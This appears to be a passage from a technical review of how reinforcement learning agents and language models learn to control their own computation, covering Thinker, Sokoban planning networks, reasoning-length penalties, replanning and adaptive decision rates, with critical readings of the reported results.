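The result for random imagined actions is stronger evidence for learned control than anything in the MCTSnet experiments, where a random simulation policy still did reasonably well. Monte Carlo tree search is a better baseline than random choice, which is a weak one, and it needed 1,280 simulations per move to match Thinker's 20 steps with the same world model. That comparison probably overstates the benefit of the learned search, because the agent also receives the world model's internal activity and can use it to pick good moves regardless of how well it searches.

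In another experiment, Chung and colleagues fixed a base policy that was barely better than random, used the game's true rules as the simulator, and showed the agent only the summary of the search. With 10 steps per move, the agent did about as well as tree search with 60 simulations. With 40 steps, it beat an exhaustive five-move search, which needs 3,905 steps. So the agent learned to search efficiently, but the comparison with tree search suggests a sixfold saving rather than one of more than sixtyfold. All these agents solved fewer than 30% of levels, which shows how much the full system depends on its trained base policy.

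The agent's learned search kept following a line of play while it looked promising and tended to reset after predicting a bad outcome, such as a permanently stuck box. Hand-written tree search instead returns to the root after adding each position. When the agent chose its real move, it took into account both the predicted returns and how often it had tried each option.

### Atari

On 57 Atari video games, Thinker's median score after 200 million frames was 261%, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. The same method without the simulator scored 102%. Thinker's base policy, which does not search, scored 160%. The agent therefore kept more than a third of the gain without search, presumably because the base policy had learned from moves chosen with search. Other methods had scored higher, including LASER at 431%.

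Thinker did best in games with fast-moving objects, such as shooting games, where the world model could predict their paths. Chung and colleagues say it offers no advantage in games where a single action changes little, such as Q\*bert, but Thinker scored 34,849 points there, compared with 18,492 for the agent without a simulator. Alien and Ms. Pac-Man fit the claim better, because Thinker scored lower than that agent in both. Most games had only one training run, so individual scores are weak evidence either way.

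### Letting the agent stop

*Dynamic Thinker* (Kevin Wang, Brown University, 2025) made two changes to Thinker. It added a "finish search" action, after which the agent's next action is real, and a computation penalty $\tau$ for every step. Thinker's agent had learned where to search within a fixed budget, and with these changes the same policy also had to judge, from the search so far, whether another step was worth the penalty.

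Wang tested it on a small packing problem. The agent has nine items with different weights and values and a knapsack that holds 20 pounds. It adds one item at a time until nothing more fits, and a perfect selection earns 1 in total. Two further versions add a bonus of 1 or 2 for a perfect selection. For comparison, Wang trained ordinary Thinker agents with fixed searches of 3 to 19 steps and, for each $\tau$, chose afterwards the length with the best return after costs. These are some of the results:

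| Version and computation cost | Dynamic Thinker: return (steps per move) | Best fixed search: return (steps per move) |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus, τ = 0.0001 | 0.981 (7.9) | 0.962 (19) |
| No bonus, τ = 0.002 | 0.933 (3.0) | 0.900 (9) |
| Bonus of 1, τ = 0.002 | 1.899 (6.9) | 1.839 (13) |
| Bonus of 1, τ = 0.008 | 1.212 (3.8) | 1.600 (9) |
| Bonus of 2, τ = 0 | 2.672 (19.8) | 2.767 (19) |
| Bonus of 2, τ = 0.0015 | 2.768 (8.7) | 2.669 (13) |

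Dynamic Thinker won in 18 of the 23 combinations that Wang reports, even though the fixed length was chosen with hindsight, which favours its rivals. The evidence is strongest without a bonus, where Dynamic Thinker won at all six values of $\tau$ and its return fell smoothly as $\tau$ rose.

The results with the bonus of 2 are harder to trust, because Dynamic Thinker's return after subtracting the computation penalty rose from 2.672 with no penalty to 2.789 at $\tau = 0.0005$, while the best achievable return cannot rise as the penalty increases. Either the penalty made a good policy easier to find, or returns varied between runs by about as much as the leads that Wang reports. Hamrick and colleagues saw something similar in 2017, when their adaptive agents beat fixed ones even with almost no penalty on computation.

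Dynamic Thinker's losses at $\tau = 0.008$ also look like a failure of training, since it could in principle have learned the same nine-step search that beat it. The full penalty for searching applied from the start of training, before the agent had learned to search usefully, and it may have learned to stop early for that reason. The fixed agents could not stop early, so they learned to search well regardless.

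The timing of the search depended on the problem. Without a bonus, at $\tau = 0.0005$, the agent did not search before choosing the first item, then searched more as the knapsack filled up. Wang suggests that the remaining problem becomes small enough for each search step to be useful. With the bonus of 2, one wrong item can rule out the bonus. In that case, at $\tau = 0.0015$, the agent often searched for the full 20 steps before its first choice, then searched less. Nobody programmed either pattern, and a fixed budget can't produce them, so they are better evidence of learned allocation than the averages are.

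### One policy for thinking and acting

In the 2017 metacontroller, a separate network chose the computations. It had its own reward, and another network proposed the actions. In Thinker, a single network chooses both computations and actions, with one memory and, apart from the temporary planning reward, one source of reward. Only its last layer is split, with separate outputs for imagined and real actions. Wang describes the result at two levels. The "internal agent" is the fast network that picks every step, and the "holistic agent" is what an observer of the real moves would see. The internal agent controls computation on most of its steps, so an engineer could no longer remove the computation controller as a separate component.

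| Question | Bayesian metalevel policy search | Thinker | Dynamic Thinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the controller observe? | Estimates of what more computation would gain, worked out from current beliefs | A summary of the search, the world model's internal activity, and its own memory | The real state and a summary of the search |
| What can it choose? | A computation, or to stop | Imagined actions, resets and, on every twentieth step, the real action | The same, and when to stop searching |
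| What is it rewarded for? | The expected worth of the final decision, minus computation costs | The game's reward (and, early on, better imagined plans) | The environment's reward, minus computation costs |
| Over what horizon? | One decision, or one plan that it cannot revise | The whole game | The whole episode, often three or four real actions |
| How do its choices reach the world? | Only by changing which option looks best when it stops | It takes the real actions itself, informed by what it has imagined | The same, and it sets how much it searches before each one |

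Thinker's memory can reach back 40 steps, or two real moves, so a plan made before one move can guide the next. In one example from Chung and colleagues, the agent imagined four plans and then followed the third for five real moves. Imagined actions also affect training, because the average return that the agent imagines from a position is part of the target used to train the world model's value estimates.

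Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a separate network to predict an agent's next five moves in Sokoban, counting a prediction as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, which searches by a hand-written rule, access to its plans raised accuracy from 40% to 87%, and Thinker's imagined actions helped by a similar amount. The hidden activity of DRC and of an agent that does not plan helped only moderately. Running those two agents forward in an accurate world model predicted their moves better, but this approach generally lost more accuracy when the model was poor. The results show that Thinker's plans help predict its later behaviour, but the study didn't alter the plans, so it doesn't show that changing a plan would change the behaviour.

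Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, built an agent that learned to plan when planning helped in a navigation task. It uses the same policy, not just the same network, to choose real and imagined actions, so any change in how it acts also changes what it imagines. Thinker has separate outputs for the two, so it can imagine moves it would never make, which is useful when searching for information.

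*Finding the Time to Think* (2026) again makes the controller and the agent separate parts of the architecture, rather than merging them. It trains a policy on top of a frozen planner to choose whether to react immediately or how many time steps to spend planning. The policy sets the whole budget in advance and does not choose which simulation runs next.

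## Deliberation learned without a separate controller, 2019 to 2026

The Thinker agents had no separate computation controller, but their designers still gave them a simulator and a list of search actions. A network with neither can also learn to plan, and some networks have learned to gain extra time for planning. These abilities are different, because a network that does the same amount of planning before every move may plan well without choosing how much to plan.

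### Nine layers for every move

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained the DRC networks that were later compared with Thinker on Sokoban. The usual version has three recurrent layers and runs through all three three times before each move, for a total of nine layer computations in sequence. Each layer keeps a short list of numbers for every square of the board and carries it over to the next move. The network outputs only a probability for each move and an estimate of future reward. It learns by an actor-critic method, which is essentially REINFORCE with that estimate as the baseline.

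The researchers defined planning by what a planner should do well, not by its mechanism. A planner should cope with new situations, learn from limited data, and improve with more time to think. After training on levels with four boxes, the network lost 3.5% of its performance on levels with seven, whereas the imagination-augmented agents of 2017 had lost 34%. To test the effect of time, the researchers held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running. The agent then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve.

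But the researchers imposed these extra steps, and they had also fixed the number of passes per move. So the improvement is evidence that the network plans, but it doesn't show that the network controls how long it plans.

### Reading and rewriting a plan

An agent could also pass these tests by using good rules of thumb. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) therefore looked for plans inside a DRC agent. The paper defines an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on the result.

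They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe had five possible answers (up, down, left, right and never) and read only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square, so it had just 160 weights. Probes that read the raw board did far worse, which means the network had computed most of this information itself.

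Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes, the probes became steadily better at predicting what it would later do.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also edited the activity. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one, and 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. Without edits, it took the short way. The edit added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short way, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long way. These are the shares of levels that the agent then solved by the long way:

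| Edited layer | Long path for the agent | Long route for the box |
|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 56.2% |
| Second | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| Third | 98.8% | 80.6% |
| Random vectors, range over the layers | 28–34% | 4–32% |

The edit specified only the start of the long route. The network filled in the rest, and its internal plan changed to match. This is hard to explain if the stored directions were only a by-product of its choices.

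Bush and colleagues also found that the probes' accuracy and the benefit from extra thinking time rose together over the first 50 million steps of training. This is weaker evidence, because many abilities improve at the same time during training.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, made a similar test on standard hard levels. Let $h$ be the network's activity and $p$ the probe's vector for a direction. Their edit is

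$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p),$$

which raises the probe's score for that direction to a chosen level $\alpha$ and changes nothing if the score is already that high. The box probe had an F1 score of 86.4%, where F1 combines how many of a probe's predictions are right with how many cases it finds. Editing with it changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. The network often did not follow an edit that would have left a box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them, the figure rose to 82.5%.

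The probe for the agent's own path had an F1 score of 72.3%, but edits made with it worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% by the looser count. The network's plan on these levels therefore seems to consist mainly of where the boxes will go.

### How the plan grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, that they could read the plan without probes. The network has 96 channels, each of which stores one number per square, and 59 of them represent future movements in particular directions. When the researchers erased what these 59 had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3%.

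They also worked out from the weights how the network builds a route:

1. Activity starts on squares next to the boxes and the targets.
2. The weights extend it square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, preferring straight lines to turns.
3. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked route and erases it, so that another can form.
4. Where two routes compete for the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

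Each pass lengthens a route by only a few squares, which helps explain why extra time improves the plan. The agent had trained on boards ten squares wide, but it solved a level 40 squares wide when the researchers multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4.

The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by comparing several plans and choosing the best. The fourth step above does at least compare parts of plans. However, the channels do not record a route's length, even though every step reduces the reward. The network usually selects a short route because the route's two ends meet first. The researchers call the network a learned optimizer whose internal objective differs harmlessly from its training reward. Whether or not it fits, that label describes how the network plans, and none of the groups of channels they describe sets how long planning lasts.

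### Pacing

The agent can nevertheless influence how long planning lasts, because the network runs again after every move. A move that achieves nothing on the board still gives the network three more passes. Additional moves can also make up for having fewer layers. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), a four-layer Sokoban agent had more complete plans at first, but a two-layer agent caught up over the next few moves.

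In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box. They recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five steps. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward and finishing a level adds 10, so a step of pacing is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than one percentage point. It could do so by helping the agent avoid a wrong push, which can make the level unsolvable.

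The results suggest that the agent paces to gain computing time. Its plans were worse than usual when it started pacing. The box probe's F1 score was 51.1% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68.1% at the same point in other episodes. The score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 at other times.

Second, time to compute could replace walking in cycles. Holding the agent still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. In another test, the researchers held the agent still just as it was about to begin a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then made the same moves that had originally followed the cycle for 30 steps or more, about the length of a typical solution.

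Third, the researchers retrained the agent with an extra action, waiting, which carried a penalty between 0.05 and 0.1. The agent waited more, instead of walking in circles, when the penalty was lower. If it had been circling only because it was wavering between two routes, it would have had no reason to switch to waiting.

This is good evidence that the agent chooses when to plan for longer, and that the choice depends on the state of its plan. The evidence that it chooses the *amount* well is weaker. As the penalty for waiting fell, the agent replaced circling with waiting, but the total time spent on both stayed about the same or fell slightly. Under the theory of 1988 to 2012, a lower penalty should lead to more computation, unless the extra steps have stopped being useful.

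Levels with longer solutions gained more from extra time, but the researchers found no correlation between the gain and a standard measure of difficulty, the number of positions that the classical search algorithm A\* had to examine. The agent needed the time to extend its routes before it pushed the first box. On levels that it solved only with six extra steps, the agent without those steps pushed that box into place about four steps too early.

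### Reasoning tokens as computations

Language models can gain computing time more directly, by writing out their reasoning before they answer. They produce text one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the network. Later tokens can also use the intermediate results in earlier ones. In terms of the meta-level decision process, the state is the text so far, writing another reasoning token is a computation, and starting the answer is the stopping action.

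When reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers, reasoning tokens carry no penalty. The model then has reason to write more whenever this helps at all, and no reason to stop once it has stopped helping. A simple correction is to subtract a charge for length:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \gamma\, l(z),$$

where $l(z)$ is the number of tokens in the reasoning $z$, and $\gamma$ is the computation cost per token, written $\tau$ in earlier systems. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.001. A further 100 tokens are then worth writing only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. If the model would already be right 98% of the time, even perfect reasoning could not justify more than 20. A uniform charge can therefore teach a model to use different amounts of reasoning on different questions, unlike the uniform quota in the gated networks of 2015. But the model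 also earns more by shortening everything, so a lower average length doesn't show that it has learned to tell questions apart.

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based their reward on Russell and Wefald's value of computation. For a question $x$ with the correct answer $y$, it is

$$R = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid z, x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma\, l(z).$$

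The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the model's own probability of giving the correct answer.

The researchers trained the model in five rounds on questions about science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. In each round, the model wrote four chains of reasoning for each question. They discarded the chains whose reward was below the average for that question and trained the model to imitate the rest. This resembles REINFORCE with a weight of one for the chains they kept and zero for the others.

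Compared with STaR, a similar method that keeps any reasoning chain leading to the correct answer, the new reward shortened reasoning without reducing accuracy. A three-billion-parameter model averaged 171 tokens instead of 223, with 50.1% accuracy instead of 47.4%. An eight-billion-parameter model averaged 146 tokens instead of 215, with 63.5% accuracy instead of 61.9%. On a separate test covering many subjects, the larger model also used fewer tokens, but its accuracy was 36.4% with the new reward and 40.2% with STaR, a difference within the margin of error.

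De Sabbata and colleagues set a high penalty of $\gamma = 0.1$ per token. Raising the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 90% adds only about 2.2 to the reward, which 22 tokens would cancel. If the researchers applied the formula exactly as printed, the best policy would seldom reason at length. The trained models still wrote about 150 tokens, probably because each round only selects among chains that the model already tends to write. Training therefore moved the models towards the balance between accuracy and length that maximizes the reward, but they may not have reached it.

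### Does length follow difficulty?

To find out whether the models had learned to adapt or just to write less, De Sabbata and colleagues split the test questions in two. Easy questions were those that the original model answered correctly without any reasoning, and the others were hard. These are the average lengths in tokens:

| Model and training | Hard questions | Easy questions | Reduction on easy ones |
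|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, STaR | 195 | 128 | 34.4% |
| 3 billion, length charge | 145 | 72 | 50.3% |
| 8 billion, STaR | 202 | 129.5 | 35.9% |
| 8 billion, length charge | 139 | 89 | 36.0% |
| 8 billion, the developer's instruction-tuned version | 228 | 226 | 0.9% |

The researchers conclude that their reward teaches models to reason adaptively, which is consistent with the smaller model's results. In the larger model, the length penalty shortened answers to easy and hard questions by nearly the same proportion, so the model seems to have learned to write less overall rather than to better distinguish easy questions from hard ones. STaR had already produced the same relative gap in length between easy and hard questions without a length penalty.

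The split between easy and hard questions also mixes difficulty with question type. Without reasoning, the original models did especially poorly on arithmetic and logic questions, so the hard group must contain a large share of them. A model could produce a gap like the one in the table by writing long answers to anything resembling arithmetic and short ones to anything resembling general knowledge, without judging the difficulty of any single question. The test on many subjects has the same limitation, since the savings were smallest in subjects such as physics and engineering and largest where the questions mostly required recall. Comparing easy and hard questions of the same type would separate difficulty from surface features.

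*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) comes closer to such a test because it uses a single type of puzzle. Its model, Agima, reasons in words and predicts images of what its plans would lead to. It first learned from examples of two-box Sokoban puzzles, in a format that considers two candidate plans. It then trained by reinforcement learning on three-box puzzles, with a reward only for solving them. The model increasingly looked ahead in response to a predicted failure, and it learned to try a third plan when the first two had failed. That choice depends on the results of earlier computation, which can't be seen from a quick look at the question. Because the reward did not penalize length, the experiment doesn't show whether the model would skip a computation that was useful but not useful enough to justify the extra computation.

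### When to write a new plan

In a long task, an agent can keep using a plan that it wrote earlier, so it also has to choose when to replace it. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, define the benefit of replanning as

$$A_{\text{plan}} = \mathbb{E}\big[V(c, p_{\text{new}}) - V(c, p_{\text{old}})\big],$$

where $V(c, p)$ is the expected future reward in situation $c$ if the agent follows plan $p$. Replanning is worthwhile when this exceeds the cost of the plan's tokens, the delay, and any instability from changing course too often. The agent never calculates this quantity. At each step, a single language model either outputs an action alone or writes a plan first, and training subtracts a charge for the plan's tokens from the game's reward.

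Before any training, the researchers instructed a model with 70 billion parameters to replan at fixed intervals in two games: Crafter, which is a survival game similar to Minecraft, and a game about exploring a partly hidden network of paths. Performance was best at intermediate intervals in both games. In the path game, the agent that replanned at every step backtracked most often. When told to plan only when necessary, a model usually planned either always or never.

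They then had the large model play 1,024 games of Crafter, replanning at a regular interval in each. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to imitate it, then trained that model further with reinforcement learning. The resulting agent did better than one trained the same way on the same actions without the plans. It also slightly outscored the 70-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning, 0.387 to 0.379, while using 85% fewer tokens. But without the imitation stage, an agent that could plan did worse than one that could not. This may be the early-training problem that Hamrick and colleagues used an entropy bonus to avoid.

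These comparisons show that written plans help. They provide less evidence about the timing of replanning, because none of the four agents trained by reinforcement learning replanned on a fixed schedule. The regular intervals in the examples did not indicate when a new plan was needed, so any sensitivity to the situation probably came from reinforcement learning. A language model acting as judge found some sensitivity: the agent appropriately replaced 41% of its plans, up from 35% before reinforcement learning, and completed 20%, up from 16%.

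The plans affected what the agent did. When people wrote plans for it, the agent followed them well enough to collect diamonds, which it never did on its own. Writing plans for the agent is a simpler counterpart to editing the Sokoban network's activity.

A higher penalty on tokens made the agent write fewer and shorter plans, with little loss of performance. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the agent had begun to plan within the network's activity. If so, the length of the written text is a poor measure of how much a trained model plans, and penalizing tokens may move some of the planning to where nobody can read it.

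| Question | Pacing Sokoban agent | Language model with a length charge | Agent that writes plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the controller observe? | The board and its own memory | The question and the reasoning so far | The situation, recent history and the current plan |
| What can it choose? | A move, which may serve only to gain time | The next token, including when to answer | Whether to replan, what to plan and how to act |
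| What is it rewarded for? | Placing boxes and finishing, minus 0.1 per step | A higher probability of the correct answer, minus a charge per token | The game's reward, minus a charge for plan tokens |
| Over what horizon? | A whole level | One question | A whole game |
| How do its choices reach the world? | It makes every move | Through the answer | It takes every action, guided by its plan |

### Starting and joining parallel threads

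In *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (2025), Pan and colleagues let the model split its reasoning into threads, so it doesn't have to work through alternatives one after another in a single chain. At any point, the model can output a "spawn" command with a list of messages. Each message starts a child thread, which sees only that message as its context, and all the children run at the same time. When a child finishes, it returns a message through a "join" command. Once all have returned, the parent continues with its earlier context and their messages, but without their full reasoning.

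*ThreadWeaver* (2025), which follows the same approach, describes it as one policy whose actions are the ordinary text tokens plus spawn and join. The model chooses whether to branch, how many threads to start and what each should work on. When several complete attempts are run and put to a majority vote, someone else sets the number of attempts, and no attempt can use another's results. The model's choices resemble those of the full tree strategy in the Imagination-based Planner, except that it can start several branches at once and describe each in words.

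The child threads cannot access one another's work before they join, so if one finds the solution early, the others have no signal to stop. MCTSnet had a similar limitation in the deeper parts of its tree.

Parallel threads also mean that computation can be measured by either total tokens or waiting time. If a parent writes 100 tokens and starts two children that write 300 each, the total is 700 tokens, but the wait is about 400 tokens long when the children run side by side. A penalty on total tokens discourages the model from starting a second thread unless its result is likely to matter. If the penalty is on waiting time, a second thread no longer than the first adds almost nothing to it, so the model would learn to start threads that are unlikely to be useful.

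## Controllers that decide whether to think at all, 2025 and 2026

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 learn to decide whether to reason at all, a choice that comes before splitting reasoning into threads. An agent that acts many times a second faces this choice because at most moments it could simply continue its last action or follow a trained habit. In some experiments, the choice also affects what another network learns.

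### A charge for every decision

An ordinary deep Q-network (DQN) playing an Atari game runs its whole network every five frames, or 12 times a second, even when nothing on the screen requires a response. In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025) let the agent choose how often to run its network. Their agent, Compute DQN, chooses an action and a duration $d$ together, where $d$ is 1, 2, 4 or 8 blocks of five frames. It repeats the action for that long without processing the screen, then decides again. Each decision incurs a penalty of $\tau$.

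The network keeps an estimate, $Q(s,o)$, of the future reward from choosing the action and duration $o$ in state $s$. Training adjusts the estimate to shrink the error

$$\delta = (r_1 - \tau) + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{d-1} r_d + \gamma^{d}\max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o),$$

where $r_1, \dots, r_d$ are the rewards during the repeat, $s'$ is the state when it ends, and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. The charge appears once, however long the repeat lasts. Holding the joystick left for eight blocks costs $\tau$, while choosing left eight times in a row costs $8\tau$. The agent therefore gains from looking again sooner only if it expects to play better by more than the extra charges.

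Orenstein and colleagues set $\tau$ separately for each game, at the average reward per decision that a fully trained ordinary DQN earns. An agent that played exactly like that DQN would therefore average zero net reward after $\tau$ is subtracted for each decision.

The researchers trained both agents on 46 games for 40 million decisions each, with 10 runs per game. Compute DQN scored higher than the ordinary agent on 75% of the games. Its largest gain was 487%, on Amidar, and its largest loss was 30%, on Demon Attack. It made 3.6 decisions per second on average instead of 12, which the researchers report as a 3.4-fold saving. Over the whole of training, its pace ranged from about 1.8 decisions per second in Freeway to about 9.2 in Double Dunk.

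### Why did the scores rise?

The aim was to save computation without losing too much performance, so the higher scores need an explanation. Orenstein and colleagues mention three possible reasons from earlier work on repeated actions. A single update can pass back the reward from several blocks, which makes it easier to learn which choices earned it. Repeating an action also carries an exploring agent further, and it may let the agent learn from less experience.

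Compute DQN may also have gained simply because it played for longer. The two agents made the same number of decisions, but Compute DQN skipped more frames between them. It saw about 660 million frames per game on average, compared with 200 million for the ordinary agent. The researchers reply that the games in which it slowed down most were not generally the ones in which it gained most.

In a more informative control experiment, they retrained the ordinary agent at a fixed four decisions per second, which gives it 600 million frames. Compute DQN still scored higher on 27 of 44 games (61%), averaging 225% of human performance against the ordinary agent's 202%. Tossing a coin for each game would produce at least 27 wins about 9% of the time.

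The researchers also tested the first explanation, using Rainbow, an improved DQN that already passes back several steps of reward at once. A version of Rainbow that could set its own pace beat the ordinary one on 57% of games while making just over two decisions per second. Part of the original advantage therefore probably came from the slower pace and the longer updates. It is still uncertain whether well-timed decisions raised the scores further, but the saving in computation doesn't depend on that.

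### When the agent looks

The better evidence that Compute DQN learned *when* to decide is how it played. In Pong, it decided more often just before the ball reached its paddle and less often while the ball was moving away. In Breakout, it decided more often as the ball sped up and the paddle shrank, then less often when the ball was trapped behind the wall of bricks. These observations come from one trained agent per game, in three games the researchers picked for a closer look.

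The agent's decision rate also changed during training. In Breakout it halved within the first million decisions, because the agent couldn't yet play well enough for a decision to be worth the penalty, then rose again as its play improved. Dynamic Thinker may have become stuck at the corresponding stage, but Compute DQN recovered, at least in these games.

Orenstein and colleagues then multiplied and divided $\tau$ by 5 and by 10. In all three games, the agents decided less often as $\tau$ rose. Their scores barely fell in Pong, but the highest values of $\tau$ lowered scores in Breakout and Asterix.

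Compute DQN saves computation by committing to an action for up to 40 frames at a time. During those frames, the agent cannot respond to what happens in the game, so skipping computation also affects how it acts.

### React or plan

The when-to-plan controller of Labiosa and Hanna also commits the agent in advance whenever it chooses a plan over the fast network's next move, because the agent carries out the plan to the end without revising it. The controller's reward counts time:

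$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{for one reactive step,} \\ -\alpha k - k & \text{for a plan of } k \text{ steps,}\end{cases}$$

where $\alpha k$ is the time spent planning and $k$ the time spent moving. At the usual setting, $\alpha = 0.5$, a ten-step plan takes 15 units. Planning is worthwhile if the fast network would need more than 15 moves to get equally far.

To judge that, the controller relies mainly on an uncertainty score. The fast network is really an ensemble of four networks that learned by imitating the planner. Where actions are continuous, each network $i$ proposes a value $\mu_{ij}$ for each component $j$ of the movement, and the score adds up how much the four proposals vary. Where the agent picks from a list of moves, the score is the entropy of the four networks' averaged probabilities $\bar P$:

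$$u(s) = \sum_j \mathrm{Var}_i[\mu_{ij}] \qquad \text{or} \qquad u(s) = -\sum_j \bar P(j)\log \bar P(j).$$

Labiosa and Hanna describe both as measures of disagreement, but the second can be high even when the networks agree. If all four rate the same two moves as equally good, the entropy is high although either move would do.

There were five tasks. Box Push is a small Sokoban with three boxes, and in DoorKey the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door. Fetch uses a robot arm with seven joints, which has to reach around obstacles. Maze and Navigation are route-finding tasks, the first on a grid and the second with continuous movement. Each task had 20 layouts, and the fast network had trained on half of them. These are the average times, where lower is better:

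| Task | Always reacting | Best fixed plan length | Learned controller | Reactive share of its choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push | 133.0 | 44.7 (medium) | 24.3 | 44% |
| DoorKey | 135.2 | 27.2 (medium) | 25.1 | 24% |
| Fetch | 132.4 | 30.0 (long) | 12.2 | 77% |
| Maze | 56.2 | 24.5 (long) | 19.3 | 51% |
| Navigation | 140.8 | 41.2 (short) | 39.6 | 20% |

The controller's lead was narrow in DoorKey and Navigation. Every method it was compared with uses one option throughout. Comparing it with a hand-written rule, such as planning whenever the uncertainty score passes some threshold, would be a stricter test of whether the switching needs to be learned.

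Labiosa and Hanna say that the controller split its choices almost equally between reacting and planning in three of the tasks, and they take this as a sign that it could tell familiar layouts from unfamiliar ones. Their figures support the near-equal split for Box Push and Maze, but hardly for DoorKey. The figures also seem to be shares of choices rather than of moves. A long plan in Box Push covers up to 15 moves and a reactive choice only one, so an equal split of choices would leave most of the moves to the planner.

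A more direct test varied the proportion of layouts that the fast network had trained on. The share of reactive choices roughly followed that proportion, and the controller stopped planning when the fast network had trained on every layout.

Removing the history or the uncertainty score did far more harm in some tasks than in others. In Box Push, the average time rose to 110.7 without the history and to 73.9 without the score. In DoorKey, neither removal added more than three units. Removing the distance to the goal shortened the average time in Box Push to 20.9. A controller can in principle ignore an input that doesn't help, so training had not found the best policy for Box Push.

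An experiment with random disturbances to the agent's movements complicates the researchers' conclusion that the controller had not learned how long to plan. With small disturbances, long plans fell from about 20% of choices to 5%, while reactive choices rose from about 45% to 70%. This is the right response, because errors build up over a long plan. The controller could apparently learn that long plans work badly, even though it did not specifically avoid them when planning was penalized more heavily.

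### Thinking as an action

When the fast network kept learning from the planner, the controller eventually stopped planning. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) offers a theory that predicts this sort of decline. The theory covers agents that learn purely from reward, without a world model, and it treats a thought as an action that changes only the agent.

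Their model, the thought Markov decision process, extends the ordinary Markov decision process with a set of thought states, a set of thought actions, and a rule for how thought actions change the thought state. At each step the agent either acts or thinks. Thinking yields no reward and leaves the world state $s$ unchanged, but it can change what the agent does next because the policy depends on both $s$ and the thought state $m$. Thinking has no explicit penalty, but each step spent on it delays later rewards and so multiplies them by the discount $\gamma$.

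Hanna and Corrado first prove that an optimal policy never thinks. If a policy took $k$ thoughts before acting in some state, its value there would be $\gamma^k$ times the value of taking the same action at once. Acting at once would be better, so the policy would not be optimal.

A policy that is still learning may nevertheless have reason to think. In policy iteration, which repeatedly replaces each choice with the one that looks best under the current policy, learning selects a thought only if

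$$\gamma\, v(s,m') > v(s,m),$$

where $v$ is the expected future reward under the current policy and $m'$ is the thought state that follows. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the thought must make the agent's prospects at least 11% better. The agent stops thinking when the next thought would no longer improve them by that much.

They illustrate this with an agent that has two thought states and walks along a corridor ten squares long. Before training, the agent always walks away from the goal in the first state and towards the goal in the second. After one round of policy iteration, it thinks first, switching to the second state, and then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it skips the thought when it is close to the goal. After ten, it never thinks, because it has learned to walk the right way in both states.

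This seems to contradict the decision theory of 1988 to 2012, in which the best controller often computes. The results differ because an optimal policy in Hanna and Corrado's model already stores the best action for every state, so thinking can add nothing. No real agent can store the best move for every chess position. Hanna and Corrado suggest that later work could ask whether thinking stays useful indefinitely for an agent with limited capacity, as it may.

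They also show that thinking can make rewards easier to find. Suppose an untrained agent reaches a goal 1% of the time without thinking and 20% of the time after the right thought. Under their condition, the option to think helps if the agent chooses that thought more than 5% of the time. This all depends on the initial policy already containing useful behavior that a thought can trigger. That would fit Paglieri and colleagues' finding that a language-model agent did worse with the option to plan unless it had first imitated examples of planning.

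Hanna and Corrado checked this condition in 11 language models by asking them to add five four-digit numbers. Without help, no model was right more than 7.2% of the time. When the prompt included the correct intermediate sums, accuracy rose to between 28.5% and 96.1%. The researchers call this forcing the model to think, but the prompt left the model only one addition to do. The test therefore shows that good thoughts would help these models, but it does not show that the models would produce such thoughts themselves.

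Their second experiment did involve learning. An agent on a five-by-five grid could move or output a letter that had no effect on the world. In pretraining, it imitated a player that headed for the lower right corner after "A" and the upper left corner after "B". The researchers then trained it with REINFORCE, rewarding it for visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left. The agent learned to output "A", walk to the first corner, output "B" and walk to the second. It learned much faster than a pretrained agent that could not output letters. Agents without pretraining learned nothing.

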